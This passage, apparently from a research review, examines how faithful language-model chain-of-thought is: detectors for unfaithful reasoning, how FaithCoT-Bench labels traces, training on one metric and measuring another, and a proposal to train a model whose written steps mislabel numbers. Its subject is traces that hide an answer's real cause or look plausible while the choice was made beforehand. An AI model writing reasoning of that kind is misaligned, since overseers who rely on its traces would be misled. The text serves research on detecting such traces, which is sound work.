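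Their labels record whether the hint changed the answer, not whether the answer depended on the written steps. Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis showed that a hint can influence an answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. A motivated trace may therefore contain steps that the answer depends on, and a probe that correctly detects the hint's influence does not identify them.

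A more ambitious detector compares the written steps with the model's computation, as finding a mislabelled step requires. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace which internal features contributed to a few informative tokens in each sentence, then turn the results into a graph with one node per sentence. A second graph represents each sentence by the model's average activations while processing it. The greater the mismatch between the two graphs, the more likely the trace is to be unfaithful.

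Their paper reports the best results so far on FaithCoT-Bench. But the benchmark's labels come from people who read the text, so the results show agreement with those readers without establishing that a large mismatch means a step does something other than what it says. To show that, the researchers would need traces in which they knew what each step did inside the model.

### Training for one metric and measuring another

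If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to score well on one should usually improve its score on the other. Sun and colleagues, whose comparison of text edits with erasure appeared earlier, test this with a method they call FaithMATE. For each question, they score several traces with one metric, then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

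Training for one of four text-editing metrics improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic problems. If the metrics were unrelated, we would expect about 36 improvements in each set. The metrics therefore appear to have something in common, but improvement on one does not reliably predict improvement on another.

Two of the metrics may conflict, since training for the adding-mistakes test made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model that uses what its steps say should pass both tests, changing its answer when 12 becomes 15 and keeping it when "12" becomes "a dozen". But training only on the first kind of edit could teach a model to react to any change in the text. This may weaken the behaviour measured by the paraphrasing test, which was the most consistent metric in the Rihanna experiment.

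Sun and colleagues also merged the weights of models they had trained for different metrics. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, merging the early-answering and filler-token models raised the early-answering score from 0.12 in the original model to 0.38, and the filler-token score from 0.15 to 0.38. The paraphrasing score, where 0 is ideal, moved from −0.022 to −0.040. The merged model loses much more confidence in its answer when its reasoning is removed, but it is slightly less stable when only the wording changes. The higher scores show that the answer depends more on the reasoning text, but not that the model uses the meaning of each sentence.

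Some of the gains came from traces that supported their answers better. Before training, one model chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health, but wrote that the main benefit of a spa was often aesthetic or stress relief. After training, it connected the choice to a fact in the question about the benefits of rest. The second trace is more coherent, which makes it more plausible to a reader, but a model could also write a more coherent argument for a choice it had already made.

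Sun and colleagues state that they measure how much the metrics agree and do not verify that any of them is valid. Two metrics could improve together because they respond to the same irrelevant feature of a trace. Checking for this requires traces of known status.

### The labels that are missing

Each study's labels represent a different property, and the results apply only to that property.

| Study | How the researchers know a trace's status | What the labels represent |
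|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Srivastava, Rihanna experiment | They edited the fact behind the answer | Whether an explanation gives the model's reason |
| FaithCoT-Bench | Experts read the trace | Whether the reasoning looks post-hoc or disconnected |
| Angdembay and colleagues; Mirtaheri and Belkin | A hint appeared to change the answer | Whether the trace leaves out a cause |
| Mittal and Arike | They replaced or deleted steps | Whether the reasoning is valid and complete |

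None of these labels directly identifies an idle step. The post-hoc label comes closest, but the step-removal results suggest that answers can depend on the text more in post-hoc traces than in faithful ones. An experimenter could get cleaner labels from models whose route to the answer is known. For example, every written step in Wang and colleagues' skip-step reasoner is idle, so a test of dependence should show no effect from changing one. A stepwise reasoner on the same problems would provide steps that the answer does depend on, for comparison.

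The Rihanna experiment provides the only direct evidence on meaning for mislabelled steps. It covers seven metrics, most of which often did no better than chance. It does not include the step-removal score, confidence measures such as NLDD, the erasure test or the implied-answer test. Researchers have compared judges and probes with human labels, hints and planted errors, but not with steps known to be mislabelled. They have not tested even the seven metrics on a step that helps to produce the answer while its wording describes something else.

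The model that swaps the digits 2 and 3 in its intermediate results would supply such steps. A researcher could train a small model to do this on calculations too long to complete without writing out steps, then confirm that it reads a written 13 as 12. Step removal and paraphrasing could both miss the false label, but an implied-answer test should expose it if the experimenter tries enough values. A judge would reject "3 boxes of 4 make 13" as bad arithmetic and miss that the model had used the right number.
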